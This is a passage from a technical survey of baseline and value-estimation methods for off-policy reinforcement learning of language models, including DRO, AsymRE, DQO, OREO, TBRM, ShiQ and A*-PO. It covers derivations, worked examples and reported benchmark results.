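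subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same for every response. That derivative is $-\tau\mu(y)\delta(y)/\pi(y)$, which means that $\mu(y)\,\delta(y)=c\,\pi(y)$ for some constant $c$. Summing over all responses gives $c=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\delta(y)]$. This average residual is $V^{\pi_V}-V$, where $V^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r-\tau\ell]$ is the best baseline for a given policy. Therefore

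$$\delta(y)=\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\left(V^{\pi_V}-V\right),$$

and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_V(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac1\tau\left[r(y)-V-\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\left(V^{\pi_V}-V\right)\right]\right).$$

The equation is implicit because $\pi_V$ appears on both sides. Without the last term in the brackets, it would be the formula for the optimal policy with $V$ in place of $V^*$. When $V$ is wrong, the probabilities from that formula do not sum to 1, and the last term corrects this. The correction is largest for responses that the trained policy favours more than the sampler did.

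To compare $\pi_V$ with $\pi^*$, subtract the same equation for the optimal policy, whose residuals are all zero. After some rearrangement,

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi^*(y)}=A+\left(V^{\pi_V}-V\right)\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\right),$$

where $A$ is the average of the left-hand side over $\mu$ and doesn't depend on $y$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of the last term. Both policies sum to one, so $\pi_V$ can't be larger than $\pi^*$ everywhere or smaller everywhere, which forces $|A|\le\varepsilon$. The two pieces together give the bound:

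$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right|\le\frac2\tau\,\max_{y'}\left|\left(V^{\pi_V}-V\right)\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y')}{\mu(y')}\right)\right|.$$

If $V$ is close to the best baseline for the policy it produces, that policy is close to optimal. But the bound takes the worst case over all responses, so it is of little use if the trained policy is much more likely than the sampler to give even one of them. This can easily happen with text. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token response 10% more likely than the sampler did, the whole response becomes $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as likely. If the policy can give a response that the sampler never could, the bound is infinite. A small temperature $\tau$ also loosens the bound, which contains the factor $2/\tau$.

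The bound also depends on $V^{\pi_V}$, which is unknown before training. Afterwards, the average residual on held-out records estimates the average of $V^{\pi_V}-V$. Errors on different prompts can cancel in this average, so it is worth computing the average separately for each kind of prompt.

### The cover letter with a wrong baseline

In the running example, 20% of the reference policy's cover letters would get a thumbs-up, $\tau=0.5$, and $V^*\approx0.41$. Suppose the log contains so many letters from the reference policy that every possible letter appears in proportion to its probability under that policy. Proposition 1 then reduces to two equations, one for letters with a thumbs-up and one for letters with a thumbs-down. Solving them numerically gives the following.

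| Fixed baseline | Success rate | Thumbs-up letters, as a multiple | Thumbs-down letters, as a multiple | Penalised reward $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no baseline) | 45% | 2.24 | 0.69 | 0.369 |
| 0.20 | 53% | 2.66 | 0.58 | 0.397 |
| 0.41 (the true $V^*$) | 65% | 3.24 | 0.44 | 0.412 |
| 0.60 | 75% | 3.74 | 0.31 | 0.400 |

With a baseline of 0.2, the target probabilities that would make every residual zero add up to 1.53. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so they fall below the targets, and the shortfall is largest for the good letters, whose probability has risen most. With a baseline of 0.6, the targets add up to only 0.69, and most of the remaining 0.31 again goes to the good letters.

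A wrong baseline has the same effect here as a wrong temperature. The policy trained with a baseline of 0.2 is optimal for $\tau\approx0.66$, and the one trained with 0.6 is optimal for $\tau\approx0.40$. Because the error differs from prompt to prompt, the model would stay too close to the reference policy on some prompts and move too far from it on others, and no single choice of $\tau$ could fix both.

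However, the policy loses only about 3% of the achievable penalised reward with a baseline of 0.2 or 0.6, and about 10% with no baseline. For a baseline of 0.2, Proposition 1 allows probabilities to be wrong by a factor of 2.2, but the largest actual error is a factor of 1.33. If real logs covered all possible responses, a rough value network would be good enough.

### When the log misses most responses

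Now suppose the logged letters make up only 1% of the reference policy's probability, and one in five still gets a thumbs-up. The other 99% belongs to letters that nobody rated. Like the casual letters in the previous section, these unrated letters can absorb any surplus or shortfall of probability, so a sufficiently flexible policy can reach zero loss with any baseline above about −1.9.

| Fixed baseline | Logged thumbs-up letters, as a multiple | Logged thumbs-down letters, as a multiple | Total probability of logged letters |
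|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 9.03 | 1.22 | 2.78% |
| 0.20 | 4.95 | 0.67 | 1.53% |
| 0.41 (the true $V^*$) | 3.24 | 0.44 | 1.00% |
| 0.60 | 2.23 | 0.30 | 0.69% |
| 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.25% |

With the correct baseline, the logged letters keep the same total probability, and probability moves only from the bad letters to the good ones. A baseline that is too low raises the group's total probability. If it is below zero, even letters that users disliked become more likely, because their rating of 0 exceeds the baseline. A baseline that is too high lowers the group's total probability, and if it is above 1, even well-liked letters become less likely.

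A low baseline makes good logged letters too likely when the log is missing some letters, but not likely enough when it contains every letter. In both cases, it pushes toward a higher total probability for the logged letters. When the log contains every letter, that total can't rise, so a low baseline can only limit the shift from bad letters to good ones.

The table treats each letter separately, but a language model can't change the probability of one letter without changing that of similar ones. Learning from good letters should therefore also improve letters outside the log. With a high baseline, training also moves probability away from the kind of text the reference model writes in general, and the ratings don't determine where it should go. Some of that probability may go to other good letters and some to text that no user would want.

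### REINFORCE with a tunable baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the level of the baseline affects off-policy training. Their method, AsymRE, applies the basic policy gradient algorithm REINFORCE to responses from another model, without importance weights or a KL penalty. For a single prompt it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\right].$$

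With ratings of 0 and 1, a model trained with a baseline of 0 imitates only the good responses, and one trained with a baseline of 1 learns only from the bad ones. Arnal and colleagues expected low baselines to work better off-policy, because a model has less to learn from another model's mistakes, which it might never make itself.

Their first theorem covers a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, and $\bar r_\mu$ denotes the sampler's mean reward. If $V<\bar r_\mu$, training converges to

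$$\pi(y)=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-c\right)}{\bar r_\mu-V},$$

with the constant $c$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The result doesn't depend on the starting policy. As $V$ rises, the set of responses that keep any probability can only shrink. If $V=\bar r_\mu$, only the responses with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$ survive, which usually means a single response. Above $\bar r_\mu$, the policy typically also collapses to one response, and the starting policy determines which.

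For example, suppose that only three cover letters would get a thumbs-up, and that the sampler writes them with probabilities 10%, 7% and 3%. The mean reward is 0.2. The formula gives these final policies:

| Baseline | First good letter | Second good letter | Third good letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 63.3% | 36.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 75.5% | 24.5% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

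All the bad letters disappear in every row. As the baseline rises, good letters disappear too, starting with the rarest. This happens because the weights $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$ add up to $\bar r_\mu-V$. While this total is positive, the positive weights outweigh the negative ones and training settles on a stable mixture. When it reaches zero, the mixture is no longer stable.

A second theorem covers repeated rounds, in which each round's trained policy becomes the sampler for the next. If $V$ is fixed below the first sampler's mean reward, no round lowers the expected reward. The policy reaches the best possible reward only if $V$ is also below a further threshold, since otherwise an early round may eliminate the best response. A very low $V$ avoids this but slows progress.

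Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a choice among 100 actions with random average rewards between 0 and 1. The sampler's mean reward was about 0.54. As the baseline approached this mean from below, the policy's expected reward rose to about 0.89, compared with 0.999 for the best action. Once the baseline reached the mean, the policy collapsed to a single action. In a test with 40 rounds of 500 steps each, policies with baselines at or above the mean never recovered. Policies with baselines just under the mean, at 0.525 and 0.54, also ended up worse than those with baselines of 0.5 or lower.

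Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An older copy of the model, updated every 250 steps, generated eight answers per problem. The baseline was their mean reward plus an offset between −0.5 and 0.3. Raising the offset toward zero from below improved training accuracy and, less strongly, test accuracy. At offsets of zero and above, both accuracies collapsed, sooner for larger offsets. In a further test on Llama with seven runs per setting, every run with an offset of 0 collapsed, while an offset of −0.1 kept training stable. They tentatively recommend −0.1, which corresponds to −0.05 for ratings of 0 and 1.

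### What limits the downward pushes

These results seem to rule out DRO's own baseline, $V^*$, which is never below the reference policy's mean reward and is about twice that mean in the cover letter example. At the start of training, this correct baseline gives an average residual of $0.2-0.41=-0.21$, so the logged letters become less likely on balance.

DRO avoids the collapse because its residual also contains $-\tau\ell$, which stops the downward push on a response once that response has become unlikely enough. This protection is weaker at small $\tau$, because the response's probability has to fall much further before the push stops. AsymRE has no such term, so its downward pushes never stop.

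Le Roux and colleagues limit the downward pushes in another way. They first trained Llama 3 8B on its own earlier answers to school math problems from GSM8K, with rewards of 1 and −1, no KL penalty and no baseline, which is equivalent to a baseline of 0. Plain REINFORCE helped at first, but by the end of training most of the model's output was degenerate. About a third of the training answers were wrong, so the baseline was below the overall mean reward. However, it was above the mean reward on problems the model usually got wrong, which may have contributed to the collapse.

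TOPR multiplies the push from each wrong answer by $\pi/\mu$, capped at 1, so a wrong answer's influence fades as the policy makes it unlikely. With this change, high baselines became useful. A baseline changes the relative weight of correct and wrong answers, and TOPR did best when correct answers had 10–20% of the total weight. For a dataset with half its answers correct, that takes a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the mean reward of 0. The best baseline therefore depends on what else limits the downward pushes, and a value that works for one method can ruin training with another. TOPR also needs the sampler's probabilities $\mu$, which a log of text and ratings may not include.

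Marek and Ryabinin report a similar problem in a small offline test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on number puzzles, using responses from a slightly altered copy of the model, and training was stable only when no reward was negative. For online training, they propose subtracting the sampler's average of $\nabla\log\pi$ from each response's gradient, token by token. A baseline error then multiplies a term that averages to zero, as it does on-policy. The correction uses the sampler's probabilities for its 128 most likely next tokens, so the log would also have to contain those probabilities.

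A deliberately low baseline needs no extra data. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times the gradient of ordinary imitation of the logged responses, as both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and Cao and colleagues show. Cao and colleagues interpret this as pessimism, the principle of avoiding responses with little data. Their performance guarantee for the correct baseline requires the logged data to cover every policy that training might consider. Lowering the baseline slightly guarantees that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data covers well. The amount to subtract is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts.

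This is a reason to prefer a slightly low value estimate to a slightly high one. But the model imitates responses with a thumbs-down too, so lowering the estimate a lot would teach it to repeat its old mistakes. The guarantee also assumes several responses per prompt, and none of these papers tests a lowered baseline with a learned value network.

### Memorised ratings

The errors considered so far are the same for every response to a prompt. With only one response per prompt, the value network can make a more damaging error by memorising the rating. Suppose it learns to output $V(x_i)=r_i$ for every prompt in the log, while the policy stays equal to the reference. Every residual is then

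$$r_i-V(x_i)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}=r_i-r_i-0=0.$$

The loss is at its minimum, but the policy has learned nothing. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the loss covers every response the reference policy can give, whereas here it covers only one.

Training on fresh responses wouldn't make this kind of baseline harmless either. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states the usual condition that the baseline must be independent of the response given the prompt. A memorised rating violates this condition because a different response might have received a different rating.

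If the value network partly memorises the ratings, the policy learns proportionally less from them. Suppose the network moves halfway from $V^*$ to each rating. For a cover letter with a thumbs-up, the baseline rises from 0.41 to 0.71, and the letter becomes 1.80 times as likely instead of 3.24 times. After a thumbs-down, the baseline falls to 0.21, and the letter's probability falls to 0.66 times its old value instead of 0.44 times. The policy looks as if it had been trained at $\tau=1$, although the loss on the logged data can still be zero.

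Both networks learn from the same residual, so whichever learns faster accounts for more of it. Faster learning in the value network helped slightly in the DRO experiments, but each prompt there had four scores, and the network's single estimate per prompt can't match four different scores. On a log with one response per prompt, the same learning rate might mostly make the value network memorise each prompt's score faster, especially over several passes through the data.

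Calculating the best baseline for each prompt directly, without a network, fails for the same reason when the prompt has only one response. The best-fitting constant is then $r-\tau\ell$, which makes the residual zero whatever the policy does. Zhang (2026) also notes this failure in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*.

DRO can therefore learn from single responses only if the value network generalises across prompts. Arnal and colleagues similarly argue that language models in general can learn from a few responses per prompt because prompts such as "Please solve 2 + 3 = ?" and "Compute 2 + 3 = ?" are nearly the same problem. The value network must predict the typical rating of responses to cover letter requests, for example, without memorising which response got a thumbs-down, as it will if it is too flexible. If it is too simple, it will give all prompts nearly the same baseline.

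Comparing the value network's errors on training prompts and held-out prompts would reveal memorisation. To prevent it, one could split the log in half, train a value network on each half, and use each network only for the prompts in the other half. A record's rating then couldn't directly influence its own baseline, but training would need a second value network, and each value network would learn from only half the data.

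## Values at every token, 2024 to 2025

DRO treats a whole response as one action, so a single residual scales the update to every token of a long solution. In late 2024, two groups returned to path consistency learning and trained a value network to predict the soft value after every token. In 2025, two more methods took these values from the language model's own logits, without a second network. Most of the experiments used math problems, because a program can check the answers.

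### What a single action leaves out

Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the tokens before $y_t$. For one response, DRO's policy gradient is

$$-\tau\,\delta\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The residual $\delta$ is the same for every token. If a solution has nine correct steps and then a mistake, training makes all ten steps less likely. Training on other solutions that share the nine steps and end correctly makes those nine more likely again, but a log may contain few such solutions.

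Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, add that DRO can't make proper use of ratings for individual steps. DRO treats the whole response as one action, so it can use only the total of these ratings, which doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

The soft value extends naturally to unfinished responses:

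$$V^*(s_t)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\right],$$

where the average runs over the reference policy's ways of finishing the text. Before the first token, this is $V^*(x)$. If the only reward comes at the end, path consistency gives

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

with the reward itself as the value of a finished response. A token should become more likely if it raises the value and less likely if it lowers it.

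Suppose the reference policy solves a problem half the time and $\tau=0.5$, so the value is 0.72. The first few steps are harmless and don't change the value. A wrong step then cuts the chance of success to 5% and the value to 0.14. The optimal policy gives the opening steps the same probability as the reference policy does, but multiplies the probability of the wrong step by 0.31 and that of the remaining text by 0.76. The product is 0.24, which is the factor that the whole-response formula gives for a failure.

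### Direct Q-function Optimization

Ji and colleagues started from soft actor-critic, a method that trains a policy, an action value $Q$ and a state value $V$. Their method, Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), drops the separate network for $Q$. The language model supplies it through the formula for the optimal policy,

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=V_\phi(s)+\tau\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $Q$ counts $\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as part of the reward. Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives a residual for each token:

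$$r_t+V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

DQO has two losses, one for the value network and one for the policy, and each is the square of the residual. Ji and colleagues note that both become DRO's loss if the whole response is treated as one action.

In this form, the final reward reaches the early tokens only through the value network's estimates. DQO therefore replaces the next value with a λ-return, a weighted average of estimates that look one, two, three or more tokens ahead and add up the rewards and penalties on the way. At $\lambda=1$ the return runs to the end of the response, and the residual becomes

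$$\delta_t=r(x,y)-V_\phi(s_t)-\tau\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}.$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ worked best. Lowering it to 0.95 reduced the accuracy of Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH. At 0.95 the return relies on value estimates about 20 tokens ahead on average, and these were probably too inaccurate. The printed formula may also have contributed to the drop, because its weights add up to less than one near the end of a response, where the reward arrives.

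Using the full return penalizes correct steps that come before a mistake. In the example above, with exact values and an untrained policy, $\delta_t$ is −0.72 for every token up to and including the wrong step, and −0.14 afterwards. The value network keeps the penalty small for tokens after the mistake, but training on other solutions still has to raise the probability of the correct steps before it.

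### A correction for old data

DQO multiplies both losses for a response by the importance weight

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,e\right),$$

which assumes that the reference policy wrote the data. Ji and colleagues explain that the best-fitting value on logged data is an average over the sampler's responses, whereas the value of the current policy is an average over its own.

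In theory, path consistency needs no such correction, but the weight is still useful because it shrinks toward zero as the policy makes a failed solution unlikely. This limits how strongly training lowers that solution's probability, much as TOPR does. Gemma reached 64.5% on GSM8K with weights on both losses and 63.5% with weights on the policy loss alone. It stayed below 59% without weights on the policy loss.

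### How DQO compared with DRO

Ji and colleagues used Gemma, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they had first trained on 4,096 long solutions from a reasoning model. Each model wrote 20 solutions per training problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers trained the first two models on GSM8K and MATH problems, and the third on 8,919 olympiad problems.

DRO used a value network, the same data as DQO, and the same search over temperatures and learning rates. Both methods ended up with $\tau=0.03$. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Scores on GSM8K and MATH use greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token), while scores on AIME 2024, a harder competition, are averages over 30 sampled answers per problem. Rejection sampling means imitating only the correct solutions.

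| Model and test | Before training | Rejection sampling | KTO | DRO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 39.7 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Gemma, MATH | 17.0 | 21.7 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2, MATH | 53.7 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Long solutions, GSM8K | 76.6 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Long solutions, MATH | 58.6 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
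| Long solutions, AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 | 17.0 | 25.3 |

DQO's lead over DRO is small for the first two models and could be due to chance on some tests. For the long-solution model, where a single residual covers the most tokens, the lead reaches 7 to 8 points on the harder tests. DRO also scored below plain imitation of correct solutions there.

This pattern fits the argument for token-level values but doesn't prove it. On GSM8K, without importance weights on DQO's policy loss, Gemma did worse with DQO than with DRO. Ji and colleagues don't say whether DRO had such weights. If it didn't, the weights may explain DQO's lead.

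DRO beat KTO in six of the seven rows, but Ji and colleagues ran KTO at DPO's learning rate, which is lower than Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

They also tested step ratings on Gemma. They cut each failed solution into segments and had the model finish it 20 times from each cut, working backwards until at least one attempt succeeded. Each segment before that cut earned a small reward. Greedy accuracy rose by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH, too little to show that the ratings helped.

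### OREO

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao et al., 2024) derives nearly the same method from path consistency learning. Offline Reasoning Optimization (OREO) trains a separate value network to minimise the average of $\delta_t^2$ over all positions in a response. The policy loss uses the same squares, but the gradient at position $t$ flows only through the log-ratio of token $t$. Otherwise late tokens would get larger updates, because they appear in the residuals of all earlier positions. A small extra KL penalty stabilises training. DQO at $\lambda=1$ makes the same updates, except that it lacks this penalty and adds importance weights.

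The math experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 10 sampled solutions per problem, and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, with a more balanced selection from 16.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
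| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| DQO, reimplemented | 75.1 | 49.4 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

The KTO row says little about KTO, whose learning rate on the smaller model was a tenth of DPO's and a hundredth of OREO's.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 79.1% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms after training with OREO and 68.7% after rejection sampling. In familiar rooms, the two methods were nearly equal, at 80.7% and 79.3%.

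Wang and colleagues didn't test DRO, but one of their variants is similar. It trains the policy only on the residual of the whole response, so its policy loss is DRO's plus the KL penalty. This variant did worse than the token-level version on math. Neither version uses importance weights, so they can't explain the difference, which makes this better evidence for token-level values than DQO's comparison with DRO. A version with one action per reasoning step did about as well as the token-level one.

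DQO and OREO both used more than one response per prompt. But long solutions to the same problem soon diverge, so most prefixes occur only once in the data, each with a single outcome. The value network therefore has to generalise across prefixes, as it would have to generalise across prompts in a log of user ratings.

### Searching with the learned values

After training, the value network can help the model choose among partial solutions. In the search used by Wang and colleagues, the model generates $B$ possible next steps for each of $B$ partial solutions, and the search keeps the $B$ results with the highest values. With $B=7$, accuracy was 11.4% higher on GSM8K and 17.9% higher on MATH than with greedy decoding. The search uses far more computation than greedy decoding because the model generates 49 candidates at each step.

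In ALFWorld, the model can't try several sequences of actions before choosing one, so it samples a few actions and takes the one with the highest value. Most of the benefit came from the first five samples.

At the exact solution, the change in value over a step equals $\tau$ times the step's log-ratio, so the search wouldn't need a value network. In practice the two differed. In one GSM8K solution, the value fell from 0.816 to 0.385 after a wrong addition, while the log-ratios showed a much smaller drop. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network has an easier task because it reads the step after the model has written it, whereas the policy must score all possible next tokens from one internal state.

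The network also seems to have learned something other than $V^*$. At OREO's temperature of 0.03, $V^*$ is 0.997 if the reference policy succeeds 90% of the time from a given point, and 0.931 if it succeeds 10% of the time. A true soft value of 0.385 would mean that the chance of recovery was about one in a billion. DQO's network was trained at the same temperature, and on another GSM8K solution its value fell from 0.67 to 0.10 after a mistake and almost to zero one segment later. These outputs look like ordinary success rates, which are what the best-fitting value predicts while the policy is still close to the reference. Success rates also suit search better than $V^*$, which hardly separates good prefixes from bad ones at such a low temperature.

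### Reading the value from the logits

A second network costs memory, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, do without it. Their method, TBRM, takes the log-sum-exp of the logits over the vocabulary,

$$v_\theta(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\mathrm{logit}_\theta(s,a)},$$

and uses $\tau v_\theta(x)$ as the baseline in DRO's squared residual. Unified PCL and Guo and colleagues' text generator obtained their values in the same way.

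The log-sum-exp $v_\theta(x)$ is a learned prediction, like the output of a value network. It sums only over the next token, so it doesn't directly compute $Z(x)$, which averages over whole responses. Training has to make the two match, which it can do by shifting the overall level of the logits.

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM finds a near-optimal policy using data from any source, provided the data cover the possible prefixes well enough. This condition is hard to meet for text because the last prefix is almost the whole response.

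The TBRM experiments trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 problems, using fresh samples at every step instead of a log. They compared TBRM with PPO, which trains a separate value network, and GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. These are the average scores over six math benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
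|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO on the larger model and ran 1.3 times as fast.

Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, gives a reason to doubt the quality of TBRM's baseline. Li trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and subtracted from each residual the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt. The share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%, but the share solved at the first attempt barely changed. All responses to a prompt share the same $v_\theta(x)$, so the subtraction cancels it, which means the loss that gave this gain made little use of the value from the logits.

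*ShiQ*, whose authors include Pierre Richemond, the first author of the DRO paper, addresses the arbitrary starting level of the logits. It takes the value of a prefix to be

$$V(s)=\tau\left(v_\theta(s)-v_{\text{ref}}(s)\right),$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-sum-exp of the reference model. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every value starts at zero, and if all rewards are zero, training changes nothing. The loss squares the residual at every token, as OREO's does.

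The method was used to train Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B on logged data. On chat data it matched Contrastive Policy Gradient, which needs two responses per prompt. Leaving out $v_{\text{ref}}$ made the results worse. A version with one residual per response did as well as the token-level version on these chats, where the reward came only at the end.

Intermediate rewards helped in a small grid world with a reward of 4 on the way to the goal and 3 at the goal. Only ShiQ, which used information about where each reward occurred, reliably collected both. ShiQ also outperformed the other methods on multi-turn tool use, though the test had only 40 examples.

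### Does sharing a network still hurt?

These results seem to conflict with Richemond and colleagues' finding that DRO did much worse when the policy's logits also served as the value. The temperature may explain part of the difference. Suppose the log-sum-exp of a pretrained model's logits starts at 20. At DRO's temperature of 1, the baseline also starts at 20, while the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. At TBRM's temperature of 0.002, the baseline starts at 0.04, a small error for rewards between 0 and 1. TBRM also trains on fresh samples, so a wrong baseline doesn't bias the average policy gradient.

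ShiQ removes the starting error at any temperature, and its results without $v_{\text{ref}}$ suggest that the starting level was at least part of DRO's problem. They don't show that shared logits are as good as a separate value network, because the version of DRO in the ShiQ experiments didn't have one. Settling that question would require comparing the two designs with the same loss and the same logged data, which hasn't been done yet.

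## Computing the normalizer instead of learning it, 2025 to 2026

Four methods from 2025 and 2026 compute a baseline without a value network. A*-PO and OAPL average over sampled responses. QRPO changes the reward so that the normalizer has a simple formula. Reward Partition Optimization sums terms from the logged responses to a prompt. The first three must generate and score new responses, and Reward Partition Optimization needs several logged responses per prompt, so none can replace the value network on a log with one user rating per prompt.

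### Estimating the value from samples

A*-PO, the sampling method of Brantley and colleagues, takes its name from the optimal advantage $A^*=r-V^*(x)$. Before training, it draws $N$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them and stores

$$\hat V(x)=\tau\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r(x,y_i)/\tau}\right).$$

During training, it draws one new response per prompt from the current policy and takes a gradient step on

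$$\left(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

This is DRO's loss with a stored number in place of the value network's output. Sampling beforehand requires no gradients, so fast text-generation software can do it in parallel.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

Write $\hat Z$ for the average inside the logarithm. It is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but its logarithm is not an unbiased estimate of $\log Z$. The logarithm curves downward, so a $\hat Z$ that is too high raises it by less than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. By Jensen's inequality,

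$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]=\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z]\le\tau\log\mathbb{E}[\hat Z]=V^*.$$

In the cover letter example, the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, so $V^*\approx0.41$ at $\tau=0.5$. If $k$ of four sampled letters would get a thumbs-up, the estimate of $V^*$ is $0.5\log(1+6.39\,k/4)$.

| Thumbs-up among four letters | Probability | Estimate $\hat V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 0 |
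| 1 | 41.0% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1 |

The average estimate is 0.33, which is 0.08 too low. For a large number of samples $N$, the shortfall is about $\tau\,\mathrm{Var}(e^{r/\tau})/(2NZ^2)$, so doubling $N$ roughly halves it. The shortfall is 0.04 with eight samples and 0.01 with 32.

Random error matters more than this bias. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29 with four samples and 0.21 with eight. All four letters fail in two cases out of five, and the estimate is then zero. With a single sample, the estimate is that sample's reward. Applying the formula to a log with one response per prompt would therefore set every baseline equal to the logged rating, as a value network does when it memorises the data.

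### What the guarantee covers

Brantley and colleagues prove a bound on how much less reward the trained policies earn than the optimal policy $\pi^*$. They assume that the model can represent $\pi^*$, that the scaled log-ratios are bounded, and that the reference policy solves every training prompt with probability at least $v>0$. Under these conditions, the method needs no special mechanism for exploring unusual responses.

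Two of the three terms in the bound shrink as training continues. The third comes from errors in $\hat V$. Apart from constants and a factor for the complexity of the policy class, it is

$$\left(\frac{\min\{e^{1/\tau}-1,\;1/v\}^2\,\log(|\mathcal X|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of training prompts and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Halving this term takes 16 times as many samples. For $\tau=0.5$, $v=0.2$, $\delta=0.1$ and 7,500 prompts, eight samples give about 2.4, although with rewards of 0 and 1 the gap can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with enough samples, but says little about the eight that the experiments used.

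The $1/v$ in the formula also requires the sampled success rate to stay reasonably close to the true one. At $\tau=0.001$, a prompt with a 20% success rate has $V^*\approx0.998$. If we draw eight samples, there is a 17% chance that all of them fail, which makes the estimate 0. The proof's error bound doesn't allow for an error this large, so the proof requires $N$ to be large enough to make these cases rare.

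### Two temperatures

In practice, Brantley and colleagues use $\tau=0.5$ to compute $\hat V$ and $\tau=0.001$ in the loss. The higher temperature gives a smoother estimate, and the lower one lets the policy move far from the reference. For a prompt with a 20% success rate, the stored $\hat V$ is around 0.41, whereas $V^*$ at the temperature used in the loss is 0.998.

On logged data, such a mismatch would bias the policy. A*-PO avoids most of this bias by training on new responses from the current policy, so the error cancels on average and the stored value mainly affects how noisy the updates are. A*-PO's good results are therefore weak evidence that eight samples would give an accurate enough baseline for off-policy training.

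The quality of the estimate still mattered. On MATH with a 3-billion-parameter model, raising $N$ from 1 to 32 increased the training reward almost steadily, while test accuracy levelled off at about $N = 8$. Lowering the temperature of the estimate from infinity, which gives the mean reward, toward 1/8 also helped. This is probably because the policy's average reward rises during training, so a stored baseline somewhat above the reference policy's mean fits better over the whole run.

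### Speed and accuracy of A*-PO

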